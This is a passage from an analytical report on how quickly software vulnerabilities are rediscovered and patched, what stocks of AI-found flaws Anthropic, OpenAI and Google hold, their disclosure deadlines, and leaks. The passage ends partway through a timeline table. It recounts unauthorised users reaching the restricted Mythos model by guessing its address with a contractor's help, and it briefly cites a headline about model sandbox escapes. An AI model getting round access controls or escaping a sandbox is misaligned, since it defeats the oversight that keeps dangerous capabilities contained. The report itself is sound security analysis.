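Herr and colleagues revised these figures after finding that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. They also dropped the first version's suggestion that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

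The revised rates are probably still too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the records include only rediscoveries made before then. Some software makers also fail to record duplicates. Google and a Finnish company found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries made within a year came in the first month. An easily found flaw is likely to be reported twice early on, while a difficult one may go unreported for years.

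### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap comes from the way Ablon and Bogart calculated their 5.7%. It is a median, so a few bad years hardly affect it. The stock also included flaws in discontinued products and flaws of uncertain status, which made the total larger but could not count as found. The survival analysis left these out, and 26 of its 127 exploits, about a fifth, failed in their first year, which is close to the rate for Android. The constant risk of 0.145 works out at 13.5% a year, close to the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found. The match may be partly luck, but the two studies' results differ much less than their best-known figures do.

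The studies also measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted every case in which two parties reported the same bug, even if the bug was hard to exploit. BUSBY's flaws had all led to exploits, and Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found only when it became public.

Neither study measured how often a rival agency secretly holds the same flaw, which is the overlap that matters most to an intelligence agency. The Shadow Brokers' release offers a rough check. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious flaws in it had already appeared in attacks and been patched. They advise treating this 20% sceptically, because nobody knows how much of the NSA's stock the five represent.

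### A simple model

Suppose a thief steals N flaws. Let r be the yearly rate at which other people find and report them, and f the yearly rate at which the makers remove them through their own work. The number still unfixed after t years is

N × e^(−(r + f)t)

where e is about 2.718. Only rediscoveries that lead to a fix count towards r. If a criminal finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, the thief loses exclusive use of it but can still use it.

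This example starts with 100 flaws that an agency was keeping secret. It uses Ablon and Bogart's 0.145 for r. It assumes 0.04 for f because code revisions removed 21 of BUSBY's flaws while outsiders found 75, a ratio of roughly one to three and a half. The value for f may be too low, since exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that revisions stopped most of their exploits from working.

The next example uses 100 flaws already reported to the software's maintainers and assumes the same r, so that only the speed of fixing differs. If maintainers take three months on average to fix a flaw, f is 4, and if they take a year, f is 1. Both values are assumptions.

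| Time after the theft | Kept secret (f = 0.04) | Reported, fixed in 3 months on average (f = 4) | Reported, fixed in a year on average (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98 | 71 | 91 |
| 3 months | 95 | 35 | 75 |
| 6 months | 91 | 13 | 56 |
| 1 year | 83 | 2 | 32 |
| 5 years | 40 | 0 | 0 |

It takes almost four years for half of the agency's flaws to stop being useful, but only two months for flaws that are fixed promptly. A thief who steals a bug tracker therefore has to write the exploits quickly. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a finished exploit. In that time, maintainers who take three months on average to fix a flaw would have fixed about 22 of every 100.

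The model's main weakness is that it assumes constant rates. BUSBY's exploits failed about twice as often in their first year as in their second, so a store of old flaws should last somewhat longer than the table suggests, and a store of new ones should last less time. The model also assumes that the maker doesn't know about the theft, so it doesn't fix the stolen flaws first.

### After the fix

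To add the patch gap to the model, let p be the yearly rate at which owners install fixes, and write k for r + f. The number of the original flaws that still work against a typical computer is then

N × (p × e^(−kt) − k × e^(−pt)) / (p − k)

If owners take six months on average to install a fix, which is again an assumption, p is 2. After a year, only two of the promptly fixed flaws still lack a fix, but 25 still work against a typical computer. Of the slowly fixed flaws, 32 lack a fix and 56 still work. For the agency's flaws, the figures are 83 and 90. The patch gap therefore matters most for flaws that makers fix quickly.

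An average also doesn't show how long the slowest owners take to patch. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. Ablon and Bogart note that nearly a million computers still had the Conficker worm six years after the patch came out. Products that their makers have abandoned will never get a patch.

### Is AI raising the rate of rediscovery?

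The clearest evidence that AI is making rediscovery more common comes from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that every day the team now saw two people report the same bug, which had "never happened before". He also wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and that most were correct.

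In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication" in bug reports from people running the same tools. According to new kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers tend to find the same AI-detected bugs at once, "often on the same day". The project now requires people to report such bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. This policy makes sense if keeping a bug secret no longer stops others from finding it. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, also blamed duplicate reports on people running the same tools (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*).

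Different AI systems, however, seem to find mostly different flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo gave three models the same code from three open-source projects. After Echo removed false alarms and repeats, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by only one. In August, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reported similarly low agreement between commercial tools.

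These results are compatible with the kernel team's experience, since people will tend to find the same bugs when they run the same model, but often won't when they run different ones. Still, 21 of the 121 issues in Echo's test, or 17%, were found by at least two models in a single exercise, compared with the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found in years of reports by everyone who was looking. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Echo's issues are only potential flaws.

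Many more people are also searching for vulnerabilities now. Wordfence, which pays for reports of flaws in software for WordPress websites, received 453% more submissions in April 2026 than in late November 2025, according to Intel 471's *How much does Anthropic's Mythos change enterprise security*. The share of submissions made with AI rose from 16% to about 66%.

AI has found some of the difficult flaws that people have missed for years, which are the kind that matter for an agency's stockpile. Forrester's *Project Glasswing* mentions a flaw in a 16-year-old line of code that automated tools had tested five million times before Mythos Preview found it. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a shortage of skilled people used to limit the search to small parts of the code, and that AI removes that limit. The post describes this as a move from "sparse" to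 "dense" sampling.

Nobody has measured how much r has risen for flaws like BUSBY's. In the model, tripling r would leave an agency with 62 of its 100 flaws after a year instead of 83, and a tenfold rise would leave it with 23.

### Faster fixes and faster exploits

AI also helps makers fix flaws. Mozilla has fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found, and Schneier points out that these will never again be available to attackers. But AI also gives maintainers more reports to check. Stenberg says that assessing each report takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick. Aspen Digital reports that maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 75 of about 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them by 22 May 2026. Several asked the company to slow down. For small projects, AI may therefore have lowered f for the time being.

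A stolen vulnerability can stay useful even after AI has written a patch for it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to a flaw without also changing how the program behaved, and they often blocked only some of the routes. A thief whose exploit uses a route that is still open can keep using it after the maker has marked the flaw as fixed. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the models would probably do better on ordinary bugs, and newer models have come out since.

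Meanwhile, attackers need less time to write an exploit. IAPS says the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These figures come from the Zero Day Clock project and should be treated with caution. *Claude Mythos found what 27 years of human review missed. Now what?* (Fortuna, 2026) cites a median of under four hours for 2024 from the same project, which suggests a quite different timeline. *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (Jericho, 2026) argues that the project's method has at least one serious flaw.

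If the project groups flaws by year of disclosure, its recent averages can include only flaws that attackers exploited quickly, because the slow cases haven't happened yet. The true fall in the time to exploitation would then be smaller than the fall in the averages, though AI very likely has made exploits faster to write. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis to avoid this problem.

Exploits are appearing faster, but so far attackers have not used a larger share of flaws. In a study of the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI (CyberScoop, 2026). Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws.

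In the model, a stolen bug list is more valuable to a thief who can write exploits quickly. A thief who needs one day loses one of the 100 reported flaws to fixes before being ready, while a thief who needs 22 days loses 22. Quick exploit writing also makes a stolen exploit less valuable, because once a patch is out, rivals who stole nothing may use the patch to build the same exploit within days.

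### From hoarding to racing

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the business research firm Forrester predicted that states would shift from "hoarding to racing". It argued that a stockpile is worth keeping only if other people can't easily find the flaws in it, and that AI has now made those flaws easy to find. Forrester therefore expects states to use their zero-days now, to steal data or gain footholds in networks that they can exploit later.

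This might be rational under the model. At the old rates, an exploit had a 69% chance of surviving two years. If r rises tenfold, the chance is 5%. An agency then has little reason to save the exploit for a future crisis, but if it uses the exploit now to gain a hidden foothold, it can keep that access after the flaw is fixed. The target may detect or copy the exploit, but that risk matters less if the exploit will soon be worthless.

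The usual reply is that slow patching will keep old stockpiles useful. Lawfare predicts that defenders will struggle with tens of thousands of new flaws and compares the near future to the early 2000s, when worms spread easily because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* also predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders, but only after a difficult 2026 and 2027, because patches reach users slowly.

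This reply is convincing when applied to criminals, who can attack whichever computers remain unpatched, but weaker when applied to intelligence agencies, which need zero-days mainly for targets that patch promptly. Industrial equipment is an important exception, because states want access to it and its operators patch slowly. Forrester therefore goes too far in calling the stockpiles "about to be useless", and it gives no evidence that any state has started using up its stockpile. But it is probably right that a zero-day now loses value faster against a well-defended target.

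States may also come to rely less on stockpiles. IAPS suggests that those with enough computing power could use AI to search a target's software for vulnerabilities when they need access. An agency that did this would keep fewer old exploits for a thief to take, and its most valuable possession would be the system that finds new ones.

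## What AI developers hold: the published figures

Among AI developers, Anthropic publishes the most detailed count of the flaws its models have found. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) tracks findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws and 629 patches. Those figures were still current on 30 November, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) included them.

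### From candidate to patch

The definitions in this table come from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | A model produced a distinct crash or a suspected flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | One of six outside security firms checked it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judged it to be a real flaw |
| Reported | 5,087 | The software's maintainers received a report |
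| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a fix after the report |

Anthropic reports findings in two ways, so the reported findings are not simply a subset of the confirmed ones. For 1,862 findings, an outside firm reproduced the flaw, rated its severity and wrote the report. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic calls all 5,087 "disclosed". Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that this means the maintainers know about them, not that the public does.

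Of the 5,087 reported findings, 629 have been patched and 4,458 have no known patch. Some of the 4,458 are probably false alarms, since no outside reviewer checked the direct reports, and maintainers may have fixed others without Anthropic noticing. But at least 1,233 of them had passed an outside review, a minimum that assumes every patch so far was for a reviewed finding.

A thief might be more interested in the confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not reported. The outside firms confirmed 6,009 findings, of which only 1,862 went to maintainers by that route, leaving 4,147. Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. No maintainer is working on a fix for such a flaw unless somebody else has reported it, so in the decay model it would lose its usefulness about as slowly as a flaw that an agency keeps secret.

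It is unclear how many of the 4,147 are really waiting to be reported. Some are duplicates, or bugs that maintainers already knew about. Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings it has reported or plans to report, has only 193 entries not yet reported. The number waiting could be a few hundred or a few thousand.

Of the 1,868 findings that the firms rated, they considered most to be serious: 189 critical and 1,222 high in severity. Maintainers tend to give lower ratings. In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

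### Why the confirmation rate does not extend to the rest

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. At that rate, the 31,590 unreviewed candidates would include nearly 30,000 more real flaws, but there are several reasons to doubt that the rate would hold.

Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity, so the firms did not review a random sample, and the other findings may well be real less often. Anthropic also counts a finding as real, or confirmed, if the bug exists, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers will not fix it because attackers cannot normally reach the affected code.

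Many findings also duplicate one another. Anthropic has marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates of its other findings and withdrawn another 419. Together these are 28% of a list meant to contain only findings worth reporting. The unreviewed candidates have been checked less, so they may contain even more duplicates.

The rise in the confirmation rate from 91.4% to 94.2% is not good evidence that the models have become more accurate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the totals for 26 August as 5,008 candidates reviewed and 4,576 confirmed. By November the firms had reviewed 1,368 more candidates, but the number confirmed had risen by 1,433. That is possible only if Anthropic or the firms changed the status of some older findings or removed them from the count. Anthropic wrote in its notes on the update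 that it had stopped counting some withdrawn findings in other totals, which may be part of the explanation.

Maintainers have sometimes confirmed a much smaller share of reports. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had looked at 34 of them by early November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but low severity, and nine were undecided. Curl is an unusually hard test because people and automated tools have searched its code for years, so most projects would probably confirm a larger share.

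Even at curl's rate of six real flaws in 25 decided cases, the unreviewed candidates would include about 7,600 real flaws, including duplicates. The actual number is probably in the thousands, but the published figures do not support a more precise estimate.

### When discovery outruns repair

How many unfixed flaws a developer holds depends on how fast new ones arrive and how long each one takes to fix. Once the store has levelled off, the average number of open reports is

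open reports = reports arriving per day × average days to fix

Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May and 5,087 by 2 November, an average of about 21 a day. At that rate, the store would level off at these sizes:

| Average time to fix | Open reports |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | About 300 |
| 90 days | About 1,900 |
| 1 year | About 7,800 |

Doubling the number of reports doubles the store of unfixed vulnerabilities, unless maintainers fix each one in half the time. But maintainers have limited hours, and each fix tends to take longer as the queue grows. As long as reports arrive faster than maintainers can fix the vulnerabilities, the store keeps growing.

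Maintainers patched 532 findings between May and November, or about three a day, while the number of reported findings without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws on 2 November, maintainers would have needed almost four years at that pace to deal with the ones they already had, though they would have rejected some rather than fixed them.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026, which put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug at two weeks. At 21 reports a day, that would mean about 300 open reports, a fifteenth of the actual number. Minor bugs may take longer to patch, which would explain part of the difference. A more important reason is probably that Anthropic could calculate the average only from bugs that maintainers had already patched. That leaves out the slow cases, as the Zero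 Day Clock's recent figures also seem to do.

Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the same update, Anthropic said its business customers had used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said open-source fixes are slower because they usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

An even longer queue of candidate vulnerabilities is waiting for review before the reporting stage. The number of candidates grew by about 174 a day, from 26,153 in late August to 37,966 on 2 November, while the outside firms reviewed about 20 a day. Reviewing the rest at that pace would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that clearing the backlog would take 2.4 years.

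Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service, OSS Scanner, sends raw reports to maintainers who sign up for them. This shortens Anthropic's queue and gets the reports to people who can fix the flaws, but those people must now do the checking. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newer model is better at finding flaws, so the number of candidates may also grow faster from now on.

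### Disclosure deadlines

Anthropic gives maintainers a deadline, after which it aims to publish a flaw whether or not they have fixed it. The revised policy in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027.

| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
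| Publication, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication, if attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait after a patch before giving full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Involving an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |

Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

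Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the change to rediscovery. The 90-day window was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months. The company no longer thinks this holds, because it sees other people finding the same flaws more often. It gives no figure for how often this happens.

Anthropic has not always kept to its existing 90-day deadline. In June Garrity counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication, and 168 more that were due to reach that point within a month. In November Anthropic confirmed that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days before it would publish. The delay may have helped the maintainers' users, but it also meant that Anthropic held unpublished flaws for longer than it had planned.

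A shorter deadline reduces what a thief can gain from the files, because a published flaw is no longer worth stealing. If Anthropic published every report after 30 to 45 days and still sent 21 a day, between 640 and 960 reported flaws would be secret at any time. A shorter deadline alone does not make users safer, because if the maintainers miss it, every attacker can read about a flaw that has no patch.

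The new deadlines will also cover fewer findings than the table suggests. They do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Direct reports made up 63% of the total in November, so if Anthropic exempts all of them, the shorter deadlines may affect only a minority of reports. Because each deadline runs from the date Anthropic sends a report, none applies to the tens of thousands of candidates it has not reported.

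### What the ledger proves

Suppose the researcher who found the Tallybook flaw wanted to prove in April that she had it, without revealing it. She could write a full description and put the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. She could publish the string in April and the file in July, and anyone could then check that she had written exactly that text by April.

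Anthropic's ledger works the same way. Each of its 7,349 entries contains a hash, made with the standard function SHA-3-512, of a file about one finding. The file names the project, locates and describes the flaw, and gives technical details, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. It also contains a separate hash of the proof-of-concept, the code or data that demonstrates the flaw.

Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, its public ledger shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic then adds the severity ratings, the status and the date of discovery. It reveals the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. Outsiders can therefore see that hundreds of critical and high-severity flaws are open, but not which software they are in.

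The hashes make it hard for Anthropic to rewrite a finding afterwards or to claim one it did not have. They do not prove that a finding is real, since a mistaken description also produces a valid hash. They are also imperfect evidence of dates, because the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. Garrity notes that the company updates the ledger in infrequent batches.

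The ledger could also help a thief slightly. Sellers of stolen exploits normally struggle to convince buyers that the goods are genuine, but anyone who obtained one of Anthropic's files could prove it was authentic by hashing it and finding the match in the ledger. Anthropic or a journalist could use the same check to confirm a leak quickly.

The descriptions, reproduction steps and proof-of-concept code stay in private files. These files are more useful to a thief than an ordinary bug list, because a model has already located each flaw and an expert has reproduced the reviewed ones. A proof-of-concept may only crash the program, so the thief might still have to write an exploit. Mythos Preview sometimes writes the exploit too. Anthropic says the model wrote one that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, using a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used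 on billions of devices.

### Who else has copies

These findings could also be stolen from organizations and people outside Anthropic. The six review firms have received 6,376 of them, an average of more than 1,000 each. Maintainers of 680 open-source projects have the reports about their own software, and some of these maintainers are volunteers with little protection against a skilled intruder. Each project's collection is small, but some of the projects are used almost everywhere. If maintainers do not respond, an outside coordinator also receives a copy.

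Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first gave other organisations access to Mythos Preview, created further collections of vulnerabilities. By 22 May, its roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. The partners' findings are separate from the open-source findings on the dashboard, and there is no public count of how many the partners have fixed. A partner that controls its own code can presumably fix it faster than open-source volunteers can fix theirs.

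Since August, Anthropic has let more companies get Mythos findings without giving them direct access to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 now scans code for business customers, who receive only the results, and that Anthropic is building it into partners' security products.

It is not public how many of these customers' findings stay on Anthropic's computers. In September the company introduced a system for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, according to Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. With zero data retention, the developer does not keep the customer's data, so a thief who broke in later should find less. It is unknown how many customers have chosen this system.

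US intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their classified systems and found flaws within hours, according to *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). The account comes from one unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press, and finding flaws does not mean that the model broke into the systems. The agencies presumably kept the results to themselves. A list of weaknesses in classified networks would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, though perhaps of little use to ordinary criminals.

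### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published results from individual projects, not a running total like Anthropic's. The largest result is in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, dated 4 November 2026. In a single run, OpenAI's system found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each. All the flaws could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

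That price affects what the list is worth to a thief. A rich government with a good enough model could pay to run a similar search itself, but a thief without such a model would have to steal the results. People were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), so some of the list was less secret than it sounds. OpenAI's system also tests whether attackers could exploit the flaws it finds, so its files may contain working exploits as well as descriptions.

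OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) argues that its models will find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix properly. Anthropic has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same progress in finding bugs. OpenAI's approach is easier on maintainers, but it lets unfixed flaws accumulate in the company's files for as long as maintainers take to fix them.

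Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each vulnerability report before it leaves the company, and a programme manager keeps the records. Staff send reports through a mailing list with restricted access. The reports typically include reproduction steps or a proof-of-concept, and sometimes a ready-made software environment to run it in. OpenAI may also share findings with CISA and similar bodies abroad. Restricting access to the list is sensible, but a mailing list still puts a copy of each message in every member's inbox.

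Several organisations knew about two PHP flaws before they became public in October. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them, and another firm, Wiz, independently discovered both. OpenAI, the two firms, PHP's maintainers, Cloudflare and others worked on the response. Preparing defences before publication required that many participants, but each one increased the risk of a leak.

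Google's Project Zero team, which searches for flaws in widely used software, announced in July 2025 that within a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the affected product's name and the date its 90-day deadline expires, but keep the technical details private. Google planned to try the same rule for Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws, and announced Big Sleep's first 20 findings that August. The rule tells users which products have unfixed flaws, information that Anthropic's ledger conceals. But attackers learn this too, and AI makes small hints more useful to them than when Google adopted the rule.

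### The critics' case

Garrity has been the most persistent outside critic of Anthropic's figures. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he calls the results a "staggering failure", mainly because the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September. He has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two of them. Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment on the criticism.

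The figure of 217 probably understates the repairs. Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patches on the same day, 208 of them made after late August, and Garrity's count of 442 also suggests that 217 is too low. The gap between 217 and 629 probably arises because the ledger marks a finding as fixed only when Anthropic discloses it, which can be weeks after the patch. But Anthropic has not reconciled the two totals, so outsiders have to guess at the reason. Even 629 patches is small compared with 5,087 reports.

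In the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that turned out to be the same bug. The 1,654 duplicates therefore aren't evidence that other people are finding the flaws first, though he also treats the jump in duplicates as a sign of this. His earlier discovery that maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them is better evidence. That was roughly one in eleven of the about 200 fixed entries in the ledger at the time, though some of those maintainers may have fixed the bug by chance while changing the code.

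If Garrity is right that many findings are false, trivial or repeated, a thief would get fewer useful flaws than the headline figure, but if he is also right that Anthropic is slow to report real flaws, the thief would have longer to use them. Both can be true, because a thief with a capable model could sort 37,966 candidates much faster than Anthropic's reviewers, who have to satisfy maintainers that each report is correct. The low rate of known attacks is only limited reassurance, since it covers only flaws that are already public.

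### What developers keep to themselves

None of the three companies appears to publish how many working exploits it holds, how many employees can open the files, or whether anyone has copied them. Anthropic's dashboard leaves out flaws in closed-source products, though the company's policy allows it to look for them with permission. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate any developer's total stock.

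Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy sets a date for deleting a finding. A company has reasons to keep old records, such as checking that a patch works or recognising a similar bug. But some old files remain useful to a thief because systems can stay unpatched after a fix is released. Vault 7 was a much larger loss because the CIA had left years of old work accessible to the thief.

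## Security failures at AI developers and early leaks of AI-found flaws

No public record shows that anyone has stolen vulnerability findings from an AI developer. Outsiders and employees have taken other things from these companies, including hardware designs, and have used a restricted model without permission. In October 2026, news of two serious PHP flaws leaked before the fix was released. Researchers had reported the flaws after an AI-assisted audit. The leak came from people who were preparing or discussing the fix, and nothing public suggests that anyone broke in to get the information.

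The clean record is not very reassuring yet, because developers have held thousands of findings only since April 2026. The CIA took ten and a half months to learn of its loss and Trenchant took two and a half years, so a theft from an AI developer this summer might still be undiscovered. A developer might also keep a known theft secret, as Microsoft did with its bug database.

### Two weeks with a restricted model

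On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that only selected organisations would get it, because the model was so good at hacking. A handful of people in a private online forum started using it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, based on an unnamed person's account and documents its reporters had seen. The group had access to the model before CISA did, according to Tech Brew (2026).

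The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the group as members of a Discord channel who collect information about unreleased AI models. They guessed Mythos's web address from how Anthropic had named its other models' addresses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they knew these naming patterns from an earlier leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. One member also worked for an Anthropic contractor. The guess probably would not have worked without that person, since a restricted service normally requires a login as well as an address.

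Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own core systems. However, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it did have access.

Members of the group said they were curious, and Bloomberg reported that they had used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. They still had access when the story came out. Outsiders cannot check how they used the model, but Anthropic or its vendor may be able to, because whoever runs a hosted model can record what users ask. The operator can also cut users off. A thief who copied the weights would escape both controls, but nobody has reported that the group copied weights or saw any of Anthropic's findings.

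They could, however, have used Mythos to find flaws themselves. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and woke up to working exploits. In two weeks, a determined group could build a small stockpile this way.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. This evidence doesn't support that conclusion, since the group had help from a contractor's employee and some luck with the address. China's interest is easier to show, as US officials have accused Chinese AI companies of training models on the outputs of American ones.

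OpenAI also disclosed a breach at a supplier in November 2025, in which an intruder took the names and email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics firm it used. A supplier that checks vulnerability findings holds much more sensitive material.

### A mistake, an intrusion and an insider

In March 2026, before Mythos launched, Anthropic left unpublished files with details of the model in a database that anyone could open, and Fortune used them to report the model's existence. Nothing public suggests that the files included vulnerability findings. But this kind of mistake defeats any protection against intruders, because anyone who finds the files can open them without a password.

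The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been stolen.

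Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, afterwards warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign states from stealing its secrets. The company disputed his description of its security. The episode matters here because people who check software flaws presumably discuss them in internal messages. An intruder who can read those messages may learn about some flaws without opening the files where the company keeps them.

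The clearest insider case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Justice Department's indictment of March 2024, he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and took more than 500, covering the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. He pasted text from them into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he was working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

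Ding kept copying for about a year, and Google does not seem to have noticed until late 2023. Like Williams at Trenchant, he had permission to read what he took. His method would also work for stealing vulnerability reports, which are mostly text and short pieces of code.

### Ten weeks of secrecy about PHP

The only known leak of important AI-found flaws began outside any AI developer. On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP released emergency patches for two flaws that could, under the right conditions, let a stranger run commands on a web server. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell, after an exploit tool shown in a screenshot that had leaked the day before.

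PHP's developers had known about part of the problem for two years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs in 2024 while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. Nobody could show how to attack it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". If the developers kept notes on the problem, a thief who read them in 2025 would have known where to look for one of the most serious flaws on the web.

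The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the problem became its top priority only in August. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026), the security firm Calif started an audit on 30 July under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. On 11 August, Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. On 24 August, another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to attack it.

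All times in this table are UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the main flaw |
| 25 September | PHP developers submit a fix for review |
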